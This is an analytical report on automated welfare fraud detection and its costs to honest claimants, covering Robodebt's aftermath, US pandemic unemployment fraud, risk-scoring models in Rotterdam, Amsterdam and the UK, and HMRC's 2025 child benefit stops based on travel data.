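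The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that departments attach relevant legal advice to Cabinet proposals and generally pause debt recovery while a person disputes the debt. It also recommended a six-year limit on recovering debts, publication of important tribunal decisions on benefits, and a consistent legal framework for automated decisions.

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March, found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials preparing the 2015 Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC found that the other four, including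 Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the result and said it supported his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice. The Royal Commission had also accepted that officials used averaging before 2015. It objected to using averaging automatically, on unconfirmed data, against people who had not agreed that the average matched their actual income.

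Before finding misconduct, the anti-corruption investigators had to be reasonably satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that it had occurred. They gathered evidence from more than 40 witnesses and questioned all six people. They did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. People accused under Robodebt of owing thousands of dollars had far less protection, and could lose a tax refund for not answering a letter.

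### The 2026 settlement

The class action also reopened because of the Royal Commission's evidence. The claimants' lawyers appealed against the 2021 settlement in September 2024, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved the agreement on 23 June. The agreement added a claim for misfeasance in public office, which covers officials who knowingly or recklessly misuse their powers, and let people claim for psychiatric illness caused by the death of someone the scheme had pursued. The judge said the scheme's lack of a legal basis had certainly become clear by 2017, but the misfeasance claim never went to trial because the parties settled.

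Legal costs of A$13.5 million and up to A$60 million for administration bring the total to A$548.5 million. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the two settlements and the A$1.763 billion in withdrawn debts. If the figure was calculated this way, most of it is money the government had no right to demand, so it overstates what Robodebt cost taxpayers. Even so, the two settlements total about A$660 million, more than a third of what the whole 2015 welfare package was supposed to save.

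Claimants had to register by May 2026 to receive a share of the new settlement. About 125,000 did, although the scheme affected an estimated 450,000 people. After the litigation funder's A$35 million commission and some smaller deductions, the compensation comes to about A$3,500 for each registered person, if all of them are eligible. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, they can choose a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment. Payments after individual assessments should begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped averaging.

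## Pandemic fraud and the cost of the opposite error, 2020 to 2026

During the Covid-19 pandemic, American unemployment programmes made the opposite mistake to MiDAS and Robodebt. They paid so quickly, and with so few checks, that fraudsters probably took more than $100 billion.

When millions of people lost their jobs in the spring of 2020, Congress added temporary federal benefits to the states' unemployment insurance. One of them, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, covered self-employed and gig workers, who usually had no employer to confirm their earnings. In *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), Dodaro testified as head of the federal audit office, GAO, that applicants could at first certify their own eligibility without documents. Another programme added $600 a week to benefits until the end of July. A thief could claim these benefits with little more than a name and a Social Security number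 from a data breach, according to *Recent trends in Social Engineering Scams* (2021).

Officials had good reasons to pay quickly. Dodaro cited 30 studies showing that expanded unemployment benefits had helped people and steadied the economy in bad times. But GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11% to 15% of the benefits paid. States had identified only $5.3 billion as fraud. GAO examined a sample of payments, matched it against other federal databases and used a statistical model to fill the gaps. The Labor Department objected that this method probably overstated the total, although Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023) notes that the department did not dispute that fraud was rampant early in the pandemic.

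### Who paid for the missed fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency was still in court over MiDAS when it switched off a screening tool called Fraud Manager to pay people faster. The accounting firm Deloitte later estimated that the agency had paid between $8.4 billion and $8.51 billion on potentially fraudulent claims by September 2021, and had avoided paying another $43.7 billion. If both estimates are right, the agency stopped about five of every six dollars that fraudsters tried to take. The Detroit Free Press's *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims* (2021) reports that 97% of the lost money was federal and at most $249 million came from state-funded benefits.

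This gave states a very different incentive from the old AFDC penalties, which had charged them for overpaying federal money. Suppose an official thinks that wrongly withholding $1,000 from an honest person does $1,000 of harm. If the official also counts the full $1,000 lost to a missed fraud, the action threshold is a 50% chance of fraud. If the official counts only the state's 2.9% share, or $29, the threshold rises to 97%, and the state should pay almost everyone. California was in a similar position. *The 2022-23 Budget* (2022), by the LAO, which advises the state's legislature, explains that California employers did not have to repay the stolen federal benefits.

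The state comptroller's auditors estimated that fraud also cost New York's regular, state-funded unemployment programme at least $11 billion in the year to March 2021, Newsday reported. The state had borrowed from the federal government to keep paying benefits, and in 2022 it charged employers about $27.60 per employee to cover interest on the loan. The loan had also paid for genuine claims, so fraud accounts for only part of that charge.

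Another argument for weighting missed fraud heavily is that stolen money is very hard to recover. By May 2023 the states had recovered $1.2 billion of fraudulent payments, around 1% of GAO's estimate. By contrast, an agency that wrongly holds up an honest claim can still pay it a week later. Criminals also reuse methods that work, so missing one false claim can lead to further losses. GAO found that 46% of 1,875 defendants convicted of pandemic fraud, across all relief programmes, faced conspiracy charges, which suggests that many belonged to organised groups.

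Missed fraud also hurt honest claimants directly, so letting doubtful claims through did not always protect them. Joe Pennacchio, who had lost a temporary job at a New York law firm, stopped getting his weekly benefits. The state told him that thieves had broken into his account and more than a thousand others. CBS New York's *Authorities Cracking Down On Scammers* reported that he had gone two months without any money at the time of the report. Other people applied for benefits, but the website rejected them because a thief had already claimed in their name.

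False claims also added to the queues. California's Employment Development Department (EDD) delayed payments to about 5 million workers. However, it was also processing record numbers of genuine claims on old computers, and its own identity checks caused some of the delay.

### Stolen identities and disputed incomes

Claiming benefits in a stranger's name is a different kind of fraud from under-reporting a week's wages. When an agency correctly refuses an identity thief, no claimant goes without rent money. Correctly finding that a worker was overpaid still affects a genuine claimant, who may have very little money and an honest explanation.

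Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. A thief may take the whole claim and disappear, whereas an overpaid worker has usually taken only part of the benefit and can repay some of it later. A mistaken identity check may briefly delay an honest person, but a mistaken fraud finding brings a debt and a penalty. The invented figures below show how much these differences can matter.

| | Stolen identity, quick check | Stolen identity, slow check | Disputed income |
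|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Hold payment for a few days | Hold payment for months | Find fraud and add a penalty |
| Cost of a missed fraud | $10,000 | $10,000 | $500 |
| Cost of acting against an honest person | $500 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Loss ratio | 20 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Action threshold | 4.8% | 50% | 91% |

An agency could therefore reasonably hold a payment over a 5% chance of identity theft, yet not call someone a fraudster over wages until it was more than 90% sure. But the low threshold depends on honest people being able to clear themselves quickly. If the agency doesn't answer its phones, a hold can do as much harm as a refusal, and the justified threshold rises tenfold.

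### California's frozen claims

California has unusually good figures on how fraud checks affected honest claimants. In December 2020, the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) hired a consultant to check nearly 10 million claims for signs of fraud. The consultant flagged 1.1 million, and EDD stopped paying them without warning. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) reports that 600,000 of the flagged claims were legitimate, and that these workers went several weeks without benefits.

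Even if all the other 500,000 claims were fraudulent, they made up only 45% of those flagged. The freeze could still be defensible. LAO thought EDD should have given people 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped payment. Suppose each claim paid California's average state benefit of $330 a week, and the freeze lasted four weeks. Waiting would have sent about $660 million to fraudsters, most of which would never have been recovered, while freezing first delayed about $792 million in payments to honest workers. On these figures, the freeze was the better choice if delaying a dollar by a month did less harm than losing 83 cents. That was probably true for workers with savings and probably false for those facing eviction. EDD could have reduced the harm to both groups by checking identities faster.

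EDD's other main response is much harder to defend. When its computers could not match an applicant's details, sometimes because the applicant had given a middle initial instead of a full middle name, it asked for documents by post. It disqualified 3.4 million claims during the pandemic, about one in four, almost all by default because the documents had not arrived or staff had not processed them in time. Some of the missing documents may have been in EDD's own field offices, which each had about 450 pounds of unopened mail. Fewer than 1% of callers to its call centres reached a member of staff.

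About 200,000 of these workers appealed, and 78% won. The same rate would not hold for the other 3.2 million, since people who filed under stolen identities are unlikely to appear at a hearing. LAO thinks the state improperly denied benefits to about 1 million workers. Legislators didn't see the scale of the problem at the time because EDD left out claims that failed for procedural reasons and reported only 705,000 denials and disqualifications to them.

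Unanswered identity checks also distorted California's estimates of fraud. EDD suspected $18.7 billion of fraud in federal benefits and $1.3 billion in state benefits, but the state figure counted people who had not confirmed their identity when asked. Many of them had already used up their benefits and had little reason to reply. An alternative estimate puts fraud in the state programme as low as $100 million.

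A review team appointed by the governor concluded in September 2020 that EDD's anti-fraud measures delayed everyone's payments without preventing fraud. Staff often cited stories about fraud to explain why they could not clear the backlog faster. The department had put great effort into scrutinising ordinary workers and still paid billions to identity thieves, so making fraud prevention a high priority was not enough to stop fraud.

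### New York's $36 billion

In February 2021 Roberta Reardon, New York's labor commissioner, told state legislators that her department had detected $36 billion in fraudulent claims and avoided paying them. She would not estimate how much it had paid on other fraudulent claims, according to the Empire Center, a New York think tank. The $36 billion equaled nearly half of the $76.3 billion in benefits that New York paid in the year to March 2021.

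The comptroller's auditors asked for evidence and published their findings in November 2022. Department officials could not support the $36 billion figure with data or analysis, and refused to give the auditors the records needed to calculate the state's losses. The auditors extrapolated their own figure of $11 billion from federal sampling. The Empire Center reported that Reardon then produced her own figure without disclosing her sources or methods. The audit also found that staff had overridden controls in the old computer system to get payments out, an approach the auditors called "pay and chase".

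New York surely blocked many false claims, but a total of blocked claims also includes genuine ones that people gave up on. If California had reported all 1.1 million of its frozen claims as fraud prevented, more than half of that total would have been genuine claims.

New York checked identities mainly through a private company, ID.me. An applicant uploads a video selfie, which the software compares with the photograph on an identity document. The company also searches its database for the same face under other names. Anyone who fails can speak to a human agent by video. New York began sending flagged claimants through this check in early 2021. It then required the check for everyone until July 2022, when it went back to checking only flagged claimants.

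About 25% of users, just over 180,000 people, could not get through the automated stage and had to go to an agent, according to the audit described in *New York's Chosen AI Keeps Users From Collecting Unemployment* (Heilweil, 2023). The company had said the usual share was 10% to 15%. Records obtained by the NYCLU (2024), a civil liberties group, show that waits for an agent often exceeded an hour in the summer of 2022. One person in Utica complained of trying for almost six weeks and being "pretty much penniless". Some people who had reported identity theft years earlier learned that they too had to pass the check before the state would deal with their reports.

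The 25% is not a rate of false accusation, because the 180,000 must have included some thieves. ID.me told Heilweil that it studied how often its staff later found they had identified fraud by mistake, but it did not share the results. When she asked the labor department how well the system performed, it told her to file a public records request. The comptroller's office said that without such data nobody could tell deterred fraudsters from genuine applicants who had given up.

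New York was also harsh with claimants whose identity nobody doubted. It reported $425 million in overpayments of state-funded benefits between 2020 and 2023 and classed nearly two-thirds of the cases as fraud, five times the national average, according to New York Focus' *New York's Labor Department Wants Your Unemployment Benefits Back*. State law did not define wilful misrepresentation, so investigators did not have to consider whether someone had made an honest mistake. Hameeda Bano, a childcare teacher who spoke little English, did not report a few hours of part-time work because a neighbour had told her she didn't have to. The state labor department demanded nearly $30,000 from her. A judge found that she had not understood the instructions, but the department appealed and won.

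This severity predated the pandemic and rested on decades of decisions by the state's appeals board. The state's own finances explain little of it, since most of the overpaid money was federal and would go back to Washington. Supporters of a bill to define fraud and forgive honest overpayments estimated that it would cost New York $2 million to $3 million a year. *Hochul Administration Pushes Back Against Unemployment Benefit Overpayment Reform* (Parrott, 2024) reports that budget officials still resisted the bill because they feared Washington would penalise the state over its nearly $7 billion unemployment debt.

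### Emergency checks in ordinary times

The temporary federal programmes ended in September 2021, but many of the identity checks stayed. According to NELP (2023), a workers' advocacy group, most states had extended them to regular unemployment benefits, where identity fraud had been rare before the pandemic. In December 2021, Michigan's governor ordered the state's unemployment agency to use Fraud Manager or a similar tool consistently, so that staff could review suspicious claims before paying them. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) describes New York's emergency fraud system becoming part of permanent operations, with new detection software included in a four-year modernisation plan.

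A fraud check that worked well in 2020 may work badly afterwards, because as fraud becomes rarer, a larger share of the people it stops are honest. Suppose a check catches 90% of thieves and wrongly stops 5% of honest applicants. If thieves make 20% of claims, as they might at the height of an attack, 82% of the people it stops are thieves. If thieves make 1% of claims, only 15% are.

Fraud prevention remained a federal priority in 2025 and 2026. GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025) urged agencies to apply the lessons of the pandemic to normal operations and future emergencies. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a House subcommittee held a hearing in March 2026 after the Labor Department's inspector general found almost $1 billion more in potentially fraudulent pandemic claims.

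In 2021 the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, moved to online identity services that used facial recognition and uploaded documents. In early 2025 it announced much stricter identity checks under pressure from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), on blind people and those with low vision, argues that removing remote alternatives without providing an accessible digital one shuts out the people disability benefits are for. A blind applicant with an honest claim may fail the check because they cannot line up their face or a document with a camera, so in such cases failure is hardly evidence of fraud.

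## Risk scores that choose whom to investigate, 2017 to 2026

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a computer model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Unlike MiDAS in Michigan, the model did not issue accusations, and an investigator had to find something wrong before the city cut anyone's benefit. Several governments now use risk scores this way. Agencies often set the cut-off score according to how many cases their staff can handle, so they can end up with a loss ratio that nobody chose.

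### How the number of investigators sets the threshold

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained Rotterdam's model, found that the city typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores. Lighthouse also gives the cut-off as the top 10%, which would be 3,000 people. When the city checked recipients at random, about 21% had broken a rule, whether deliberately or not. According to the city's internal documents, the model was 50% more accurate than random selection.

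If that means the model found violations one and a half times as often, checking the top 1,000 people would uncover about 315 violations and subject 685 people to needless investigations. The loss ratio now compares a missed violation with a needless investigation instead of a false accusation. The 1,000 checks are worth making only if missing a violation is at least 2.2 times as bad as investigating someone who has done nothing wrong, including the staff time the investigation takes.

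The ratio at the cut-off is higher, because 31.5% is the average for all 1,000 people. The chances below are invented but fit that average.

| Checks the staff can make | Chance of a violation at the cut-off | Minimum loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 31% | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 28% | 2.6 |
| 3,000 | 25% | 3.0 |

Hiring investigators lowers the threshold and a hiring freeze raises it, even if nobody's view of the two errors changes. The threshold also changes with recipients' behaviour. If violations became half as common, the city would still investigate 1,000 people, but the chance of a violation at the cut-off would fall to about 14% and the minimum ratio would rise to about 6.

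The number of checks also limits how much fraud the city can find. If 21% of 30,000 recipients have broken a rule, there are 6,300 violations, and 315 is 5% of them. Even if every check found a violation, the city would miss 5,300. An agency that chose its loss ratio first would instead find the score below which a check isn't worthwhile, then hire enough people to check everyone above it. If Rotterdam had considered the two errors equally bad, it should have investigated only people with at least a 50% chance of a violation, and a model this weak might have identified very few of them.

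### Learning only from people already investigated

A model of this kind, like the Dutch childcare model, is trained on cases that officials have already judged, so its data leave out any fraud by people who were never investigated.

Suppose two districts each have 10,000 recipients, and 20% of the recipients in each break the rules. In the first district, investigators follow up 400 tips and find 200 violations. In the second, they check 400 people at random and find 80. A model trained on these cases will rate people in the first district as two and a half times as risky, although the real rates are equal. If the city then makes 800 checks in the first district without tips, it will find about 160 violations. Retraining on all the cases lowers that district's apparent rate to 30%, still above the second district's 20%. The city will keep targeting the first district, and most of the 2,000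 rule-breakers in the second may go undetected.

Rotterdam's training data combined random checks with anonymous tips, earlier selections by the model and investigations of particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the data had a violation on record, compared with 21% in the random sample. The data included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. Yet age influenced the scores more than any other characteristic, and younger people received higher risk scores.

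### Who scored high in Rotterdam

The city built the model with the consulting firm Accenture. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills, relationships and caseworkers' opinions, some of them about physical appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people by up to nine questions. Each new tree was built to correct the errors of those before it. The model gave each person a score between 0 and 1.

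Rotterdam gave Lighthouse Reports the model but refused to release the training data, then accidentally left the data in the source code of some charts. The journalists could therefore change one characteristic for everyone, keep the rest the same and compare the scores. Changing everyone's Dutch from good to poor multiplied the number of people above the high-risk threshold by 2.2. Changing everyone from a man to a woman raised the number by 25%. People with money problems were more than twice as likely to be above the threshold as people without them, though this comparison did not hold other characteristics constant. In a test that combined several traits, migrant mothers were more than five times as likely to be above it as single Dutch men.

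These differences do not prove that the model was wrong about any group, because the journalists never got the outcomes of the investigations. They could not check whether, for example, women with high scores had broken the rules less often than men with the same scores. The evidence on accuracy is more damaging. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's own performance chart, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if checks guided by the model really found 315 violations where random checks would have found 210, but this is a small improvement for a model that used 315 facts about everyone on welfare.

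Some people with high scores only had to send in bank statements or proof of address. Others had investigators in their homes, reportedly going through the laundry and counting toothbrushes to see who lived there. Rotterdam reduced or ended people's benefits, or demanded large repayments, over small errors. The city said it wanted to find changes in people's circumstances quickly, so that nobody received too much or too little for long. That aim is reasonable, and early correction keeps debts small, but home visits are heavy-handed for correcting paperwork errors.

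The model's code included a test for whether the model selected too many people of a particular age or gender or from a particular district, but the city confirmed it had not used the test. The city changed the list of characteristics four times, found bias it could not remove, and stopped using the model in 2021.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried much harder to build a fair model. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes Smart Check, which scored new welfare applications. The city hoped it would eventually replace the caseworkers who chose which applications to investigate. More than half of these investigations were finding nothing wrong, so the city wanted to conduct fewer of them and have better grounds for each.

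The developers used only 15 characteristics, including a person's assets and earlier benefit claims. They left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised a score.

The first version still wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. In response, the developers reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence on the model than others. In tests, the corrected version wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at similar rates.

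In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did, and was no better at identifying those who should be investigated. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project later that year.

A pilot of this size gives only a rough measure of bias. If every applicant in two groups of 800 honest applicants has a 10% chance of being flagged, luck alone can easily produce a gap of two or three percentage points between the groups. A bias correction that works on old cases may also fail on new ones because different people apply. But the main argument for Smart Check had been that it would reduce the number of investigations, and the pilot was large enough to show that it was not doing so.

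The city's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits, had opposed Smart Check before the pilot. Its members worried about how the system would affect people whose lives were already precarious. They objected to having an algorithm cast suspicion on applicants at all, so the developers could not have settled the disagreement by improving the reweighting meant to spread wrongful suspicion evenly.

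### Britain's model for benefit advances

People who cannot wait for their first Universal Credit payment can ask DWP for an advance. Before the pandemic, criminals exploited this with around 100,000 fraudulent claims in 18 months. Since May 2022, a model has scored each request, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). If the score is above a threshold, DWP pauses the payment until a caseworker reviews the request and decides whether to pay.

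The process has some good safeguards. DWP does not tell caseworkers the score or whether the model picked the request, and it also sends them a random sample of requests that the model scored as low-risk. This makes it harder for them to presume guilt, and it lets DWP look for fraud that the model misses. The median delay for honest people whom the model flags is one day. DWP used to interview all claimants before it paid an advance, so many people now face fewer checks.

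DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an assessment of the model's fairness, reports that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as often as random checks do. DWP does not publish the share of flagged requests that are fraudulent. It estimates that fraud and error accounted for between nothing and £60 million of the £0.8 billion it advanced in 2024–25, or at most 7.5%. If the same share of randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, at most about 22% of the requests the model flagged would be. Wrongly flagging the rest may be acceptable when the usual consequence is a day's wait and a request for more evidence.

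The assessment compares how often the model refers different groups and how often those referrals are correct. It compares age groups with people aged 35 to 44, and foreign nationals with UK nationals.

| Group | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

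If 20% of referrals were correct in each comparison group, people aged 55 to 65 would face about 3.1 times as many mistaken referrals per request as people aged 35 to 44. Non-UK nationals would face about 2.3 times as many as UK nationals, although the model is almost equally precise for both. DWP rightly said that a high referral rate does not mean a group is more dishonest, because fraudsters lie about their circumstances, but honest people in the group still have to find the extra evidence. DWP counts a referral as correct whenever the caseworker refuses the advance, so wrongful refusals raise the model's measured precision.

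DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination, but decided to retrain the model. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in Britain, then investigated. It closed its inquiry in August 2026 with *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), after DWP showed IMA officials classified evidence that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. This is weak reassurance, because the first version of Smart Check had treated migrants worse without using nationality. Other outsiders have little evidence with which to judge the model, because DWP withholds from its public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, how often it uses the model and how representative the training data are.

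The model's benefits are also fairly small. Schofield, DWP's most senior civil servant, told MPs in a letter (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025) that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that caseworkers then rejected. He credited DWP's wider controls with preventing much more. But DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure what share of advance requests are fraudulent, so it is hard to tell how much the model contributed.

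### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of the referrals had proved correct, and how the results differed between groups. In its answer (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026), DWP gave no figures and said that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This can be true of the advances model, which sends requests to a caseworker for review, but the distinction may not matter to someone who needs the money for food and has to wait for the review.

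Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to help pick Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review, which checks existing claims for mistakes and fraud. DWP said staff would make all decisions. Researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

The programme already selected most of its cases using rules drawn from data. The National Audit Office found that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, below the 24% DWP had expected. DWP's random sampling for its annual fraud statistics found errors in 24% of claims, so targeting appeared to do worse than random selection. But the random checks counted any error of 10p or more, while the reviews looked for larger ones, so the comparison is not quite fair.

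The programme grew from seven agents in February 2022 to 3,100 DWP staff by April 2024, and a contractor later added about 2,600 more. If the selection rules work, each expansion should reach claims that are less likely to contain errors. The reviews had saved £581 million by March 2025, and DWP expects them to save £13.6 billion by March 2030.

A better model could spare many people a review. To find 200,000 incorrect claims, DWP needs a million reviews if 20% of them uncover an error, but only about 667,000 if 30% do. Whether claimants benefit depends on what DWP does with the staff this frees, and its large savings target gives it good reason to have them review other people.

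A review can seriously harm a claimant, however DWP selects the claim. In December 2026, Disability News Service reported in *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* that DWP had repeatedly reviewed a woman's claim despite knowing about her history of suicidal thoughts.

### Student grants and calls for a halt

Other European countries also use such scores. DWP told the National Audit Office that Denmark has around 100 machine learning models to help tackle fraud. Amnesty International has reported discriminatory systems in Denmark and France. In Sweden, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported in 2024 that the social insurance agency's model disproportionately selected women and people with foreign backgrounds for checks on a benefit for parents of sick children.

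A much simpler system caused similar problems in the Netherlands. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used a risk profile to look for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. The profile scored students on their age, type of education and distance from their parents' address. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* explains that the developers relied on experience and "common sense" and that DUO never evaluated the profile. Students in vocational education automatically scored higher than those in higher education. All three criteria correlated with ethnic background, so students with a non-European migration background were more likely to get a high score. Caseworkers then chose whom to visit at home, using further criteria that probably had the same effect.

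As in the childcare scandal, harsh rules made biased selection more harmful. A change in the law had lowered the burden of proof for DUO and allowed it to fine students as well as reclaim the money. In October 2024 a court annulled one decision because a discriminatory profile had led DUO to the student. The next month the education minister promised to reverse every decision based on the system and pay the students back. Some of these students must have broken the rules, so the state gave up correct findings of fraud because of how it had chosen whom to check.

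In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times (2026) reported. The drawbacks of a halt depend on how good the profiling is. On the Rotterdam figures, 1,000 random checks would find 210 violations, compared with 315 for the same number of profiled checks, and would needlessly investigate 790 people instead of 685. But with random checks, migrant mothers would be no more likely than anyone else to face a home visit, and the city would learn how common violations are among people it had never thought to check.

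## Payments stopped or refused on a data match, 2020 to 2026

In the autumn of 2025 the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped paying child benefit to 23,794 claimants because travel records appeared to show that they had left the country. Unlike Rotterdam, HMRC acted on the data match alone and asked for proof afterwards. Most of the claimants turned out to be entitled to the money. South Africa has used automated data checks since 2020 to refuse a grant to people who appear to have an income.

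### The travel-data pilot

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually stop being eligible, but HMRC may have no contact with a family until the child turns 16, so it can keep paying for years. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find these families with travel data from the Home Office, the interior ministry. The data covers people who were due to travel, including some who never boarded. The Home Office warned HMRC not to rely on the data alone to decide where someone lived.

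HMRC tested the method between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office picked out those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks, and HMRC looked into 4,183 of them. Experienced staff first checked PAYE payroll tax records and dropped 527 people who still seemed to be working in Britain. HMRC stopped payment to the other 3,656 and asked them for evidence. It found 2,245 (61%) ineligible and 1,411 eligible.

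HMRC ended the benefit of anyone who did not reply, so the 61% may include some eligible people. But ineligible claims were a real problem. A sample of 200,000 included 2,245 ineligible people, which suggests about 77,000 among all claimants, and HMRC forecast savings of £366 million over five years.

### What HMRC changed before the rollout

In May 2025, staff at a workshop decided to move the PAYE check to the end of the process. The experienced staff meant to do the work were not yet available, and HMRC thought the check was too difficult for their temporary replacements. A minister later told Parliament that HMRC had removed the check to "streamline the process", according to Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026).

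The travel data also went back five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC did not notice until the rollout had begun. Some of the matches therefore concerned children born after their parent's supposed absence. Because the data covered only flights, people who flew out and came back by ferry, train or across the Irish land border seemed never to have returned. James Willis, an engineer from Devon, lost the payments for his two-year-old son after a brief trip to Ireland for his sister's funeral. HMRC told him that restarting the payments could take up to ten weeks once it had his documents, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*.

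Claimants had a month to send travel tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary of medical records. HMRC also sent an untested 14-page form with 73 questions to anyone whose trip was to a country in the European Economic Area, probably the majority. It ended the benefit for claimants who did not reply.

By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed that 8,829 of the claimants were eligible and had cleared another 5,327 through PAYE records, together 59% of the total. It had found 38% ineligible, and 3% of cases were still open. Some accounts give a higher error rate because HMRC told MPs in January that it had resumed 17,048 payments, or 72% (PublicTechnology, *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle*, 2026). HMRC corrected its figures in March, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). The 59% may still be somewhat too high because HMRC had begun to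 let people confirm eligibility by phone without documents.

Like Australia's Robodebt scheme, HMRC demanded evidence from people when it could have checked its own records. It already held those that cleared the 5,327 people. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, decided to stop each payment, but this gave people little protection because those staff no longer checked payroll records first.

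### Stopping payment before or after the review

HMRC had some reason to stop payment first. Someone who has moved abroad has little incentive to answer a letter while the money keeps arriving, and most of the people whose payments HMRC stopped in the pilot were ineligible.

As with California's frozen claims, the better choice depends on how much harm a delay does. Suppose a review takes a month. Let q be the share of claimants who are ineligible, and h the harm of delaying £1 by a month, compared with losing £1 of public money. Stopping first does less harm if

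h < q / (1 − q)

| | Ineligible | Eligible | Stopping first is better if delaying £1 does less harm than losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, after the PAYE check | 2,245 | 1,411 | £1.59 |
| First rollout | 9,010 | 14,156 | £0.64 |

Families normally get delayed money back, so the pilot's figures gave fairly good support for stopping payment first. The rollout's figures gave much weaker support, and weaker still if HMRC could later recover some overpayments. If it could recover half, the limit would fall to 32p. HMRC's internal auditors found that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the changes. The closest HMRC came to recording the harm from a wrongful stop was its expectation, before the rollout, that eligible claimants would face only a "small additional administrational burden".

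Child benefit averages about £160 a month per family. Stopping it a month early withheld about £2.3 million from eligible families to keep £1.4 million from ineligible ones. HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, so giving everyone a month's notice would have cost just over 2% of the savings. Child benefit is not only for the poor, so many families could manage without £160 for a month, but HMRC did not know which ones.

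HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of October 2025, checked payroll records and backdated the payments it restored. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. When it restarted the scheme in March 2026, it restored the early PAYE check, added ferry and rail data, and asked for two kinds of document instead of four. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payment, and another month before it decides. This keeps most of the advantage of stopping payment first, because people who ignore the letter still lose their money, without cutting off those who reply.

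The head of the National Audit Office said that HMRC "did not strike the right balance" between detecting fraud and managing the effects on claimants, according to *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), welcomed the audit in a letter to MPs in September. The Public Accounts Committee, Parliament's spending watchdog, has also opened an inquiry, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*.

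### South Africa's R624 test

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who could not support themselves during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month to about 8 million people. Applicants qualify only if their income is no more than R624 a month. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks this every month against government databases and the deposits in each person's bank account. If the two disagree, SASSA uses the bank result.

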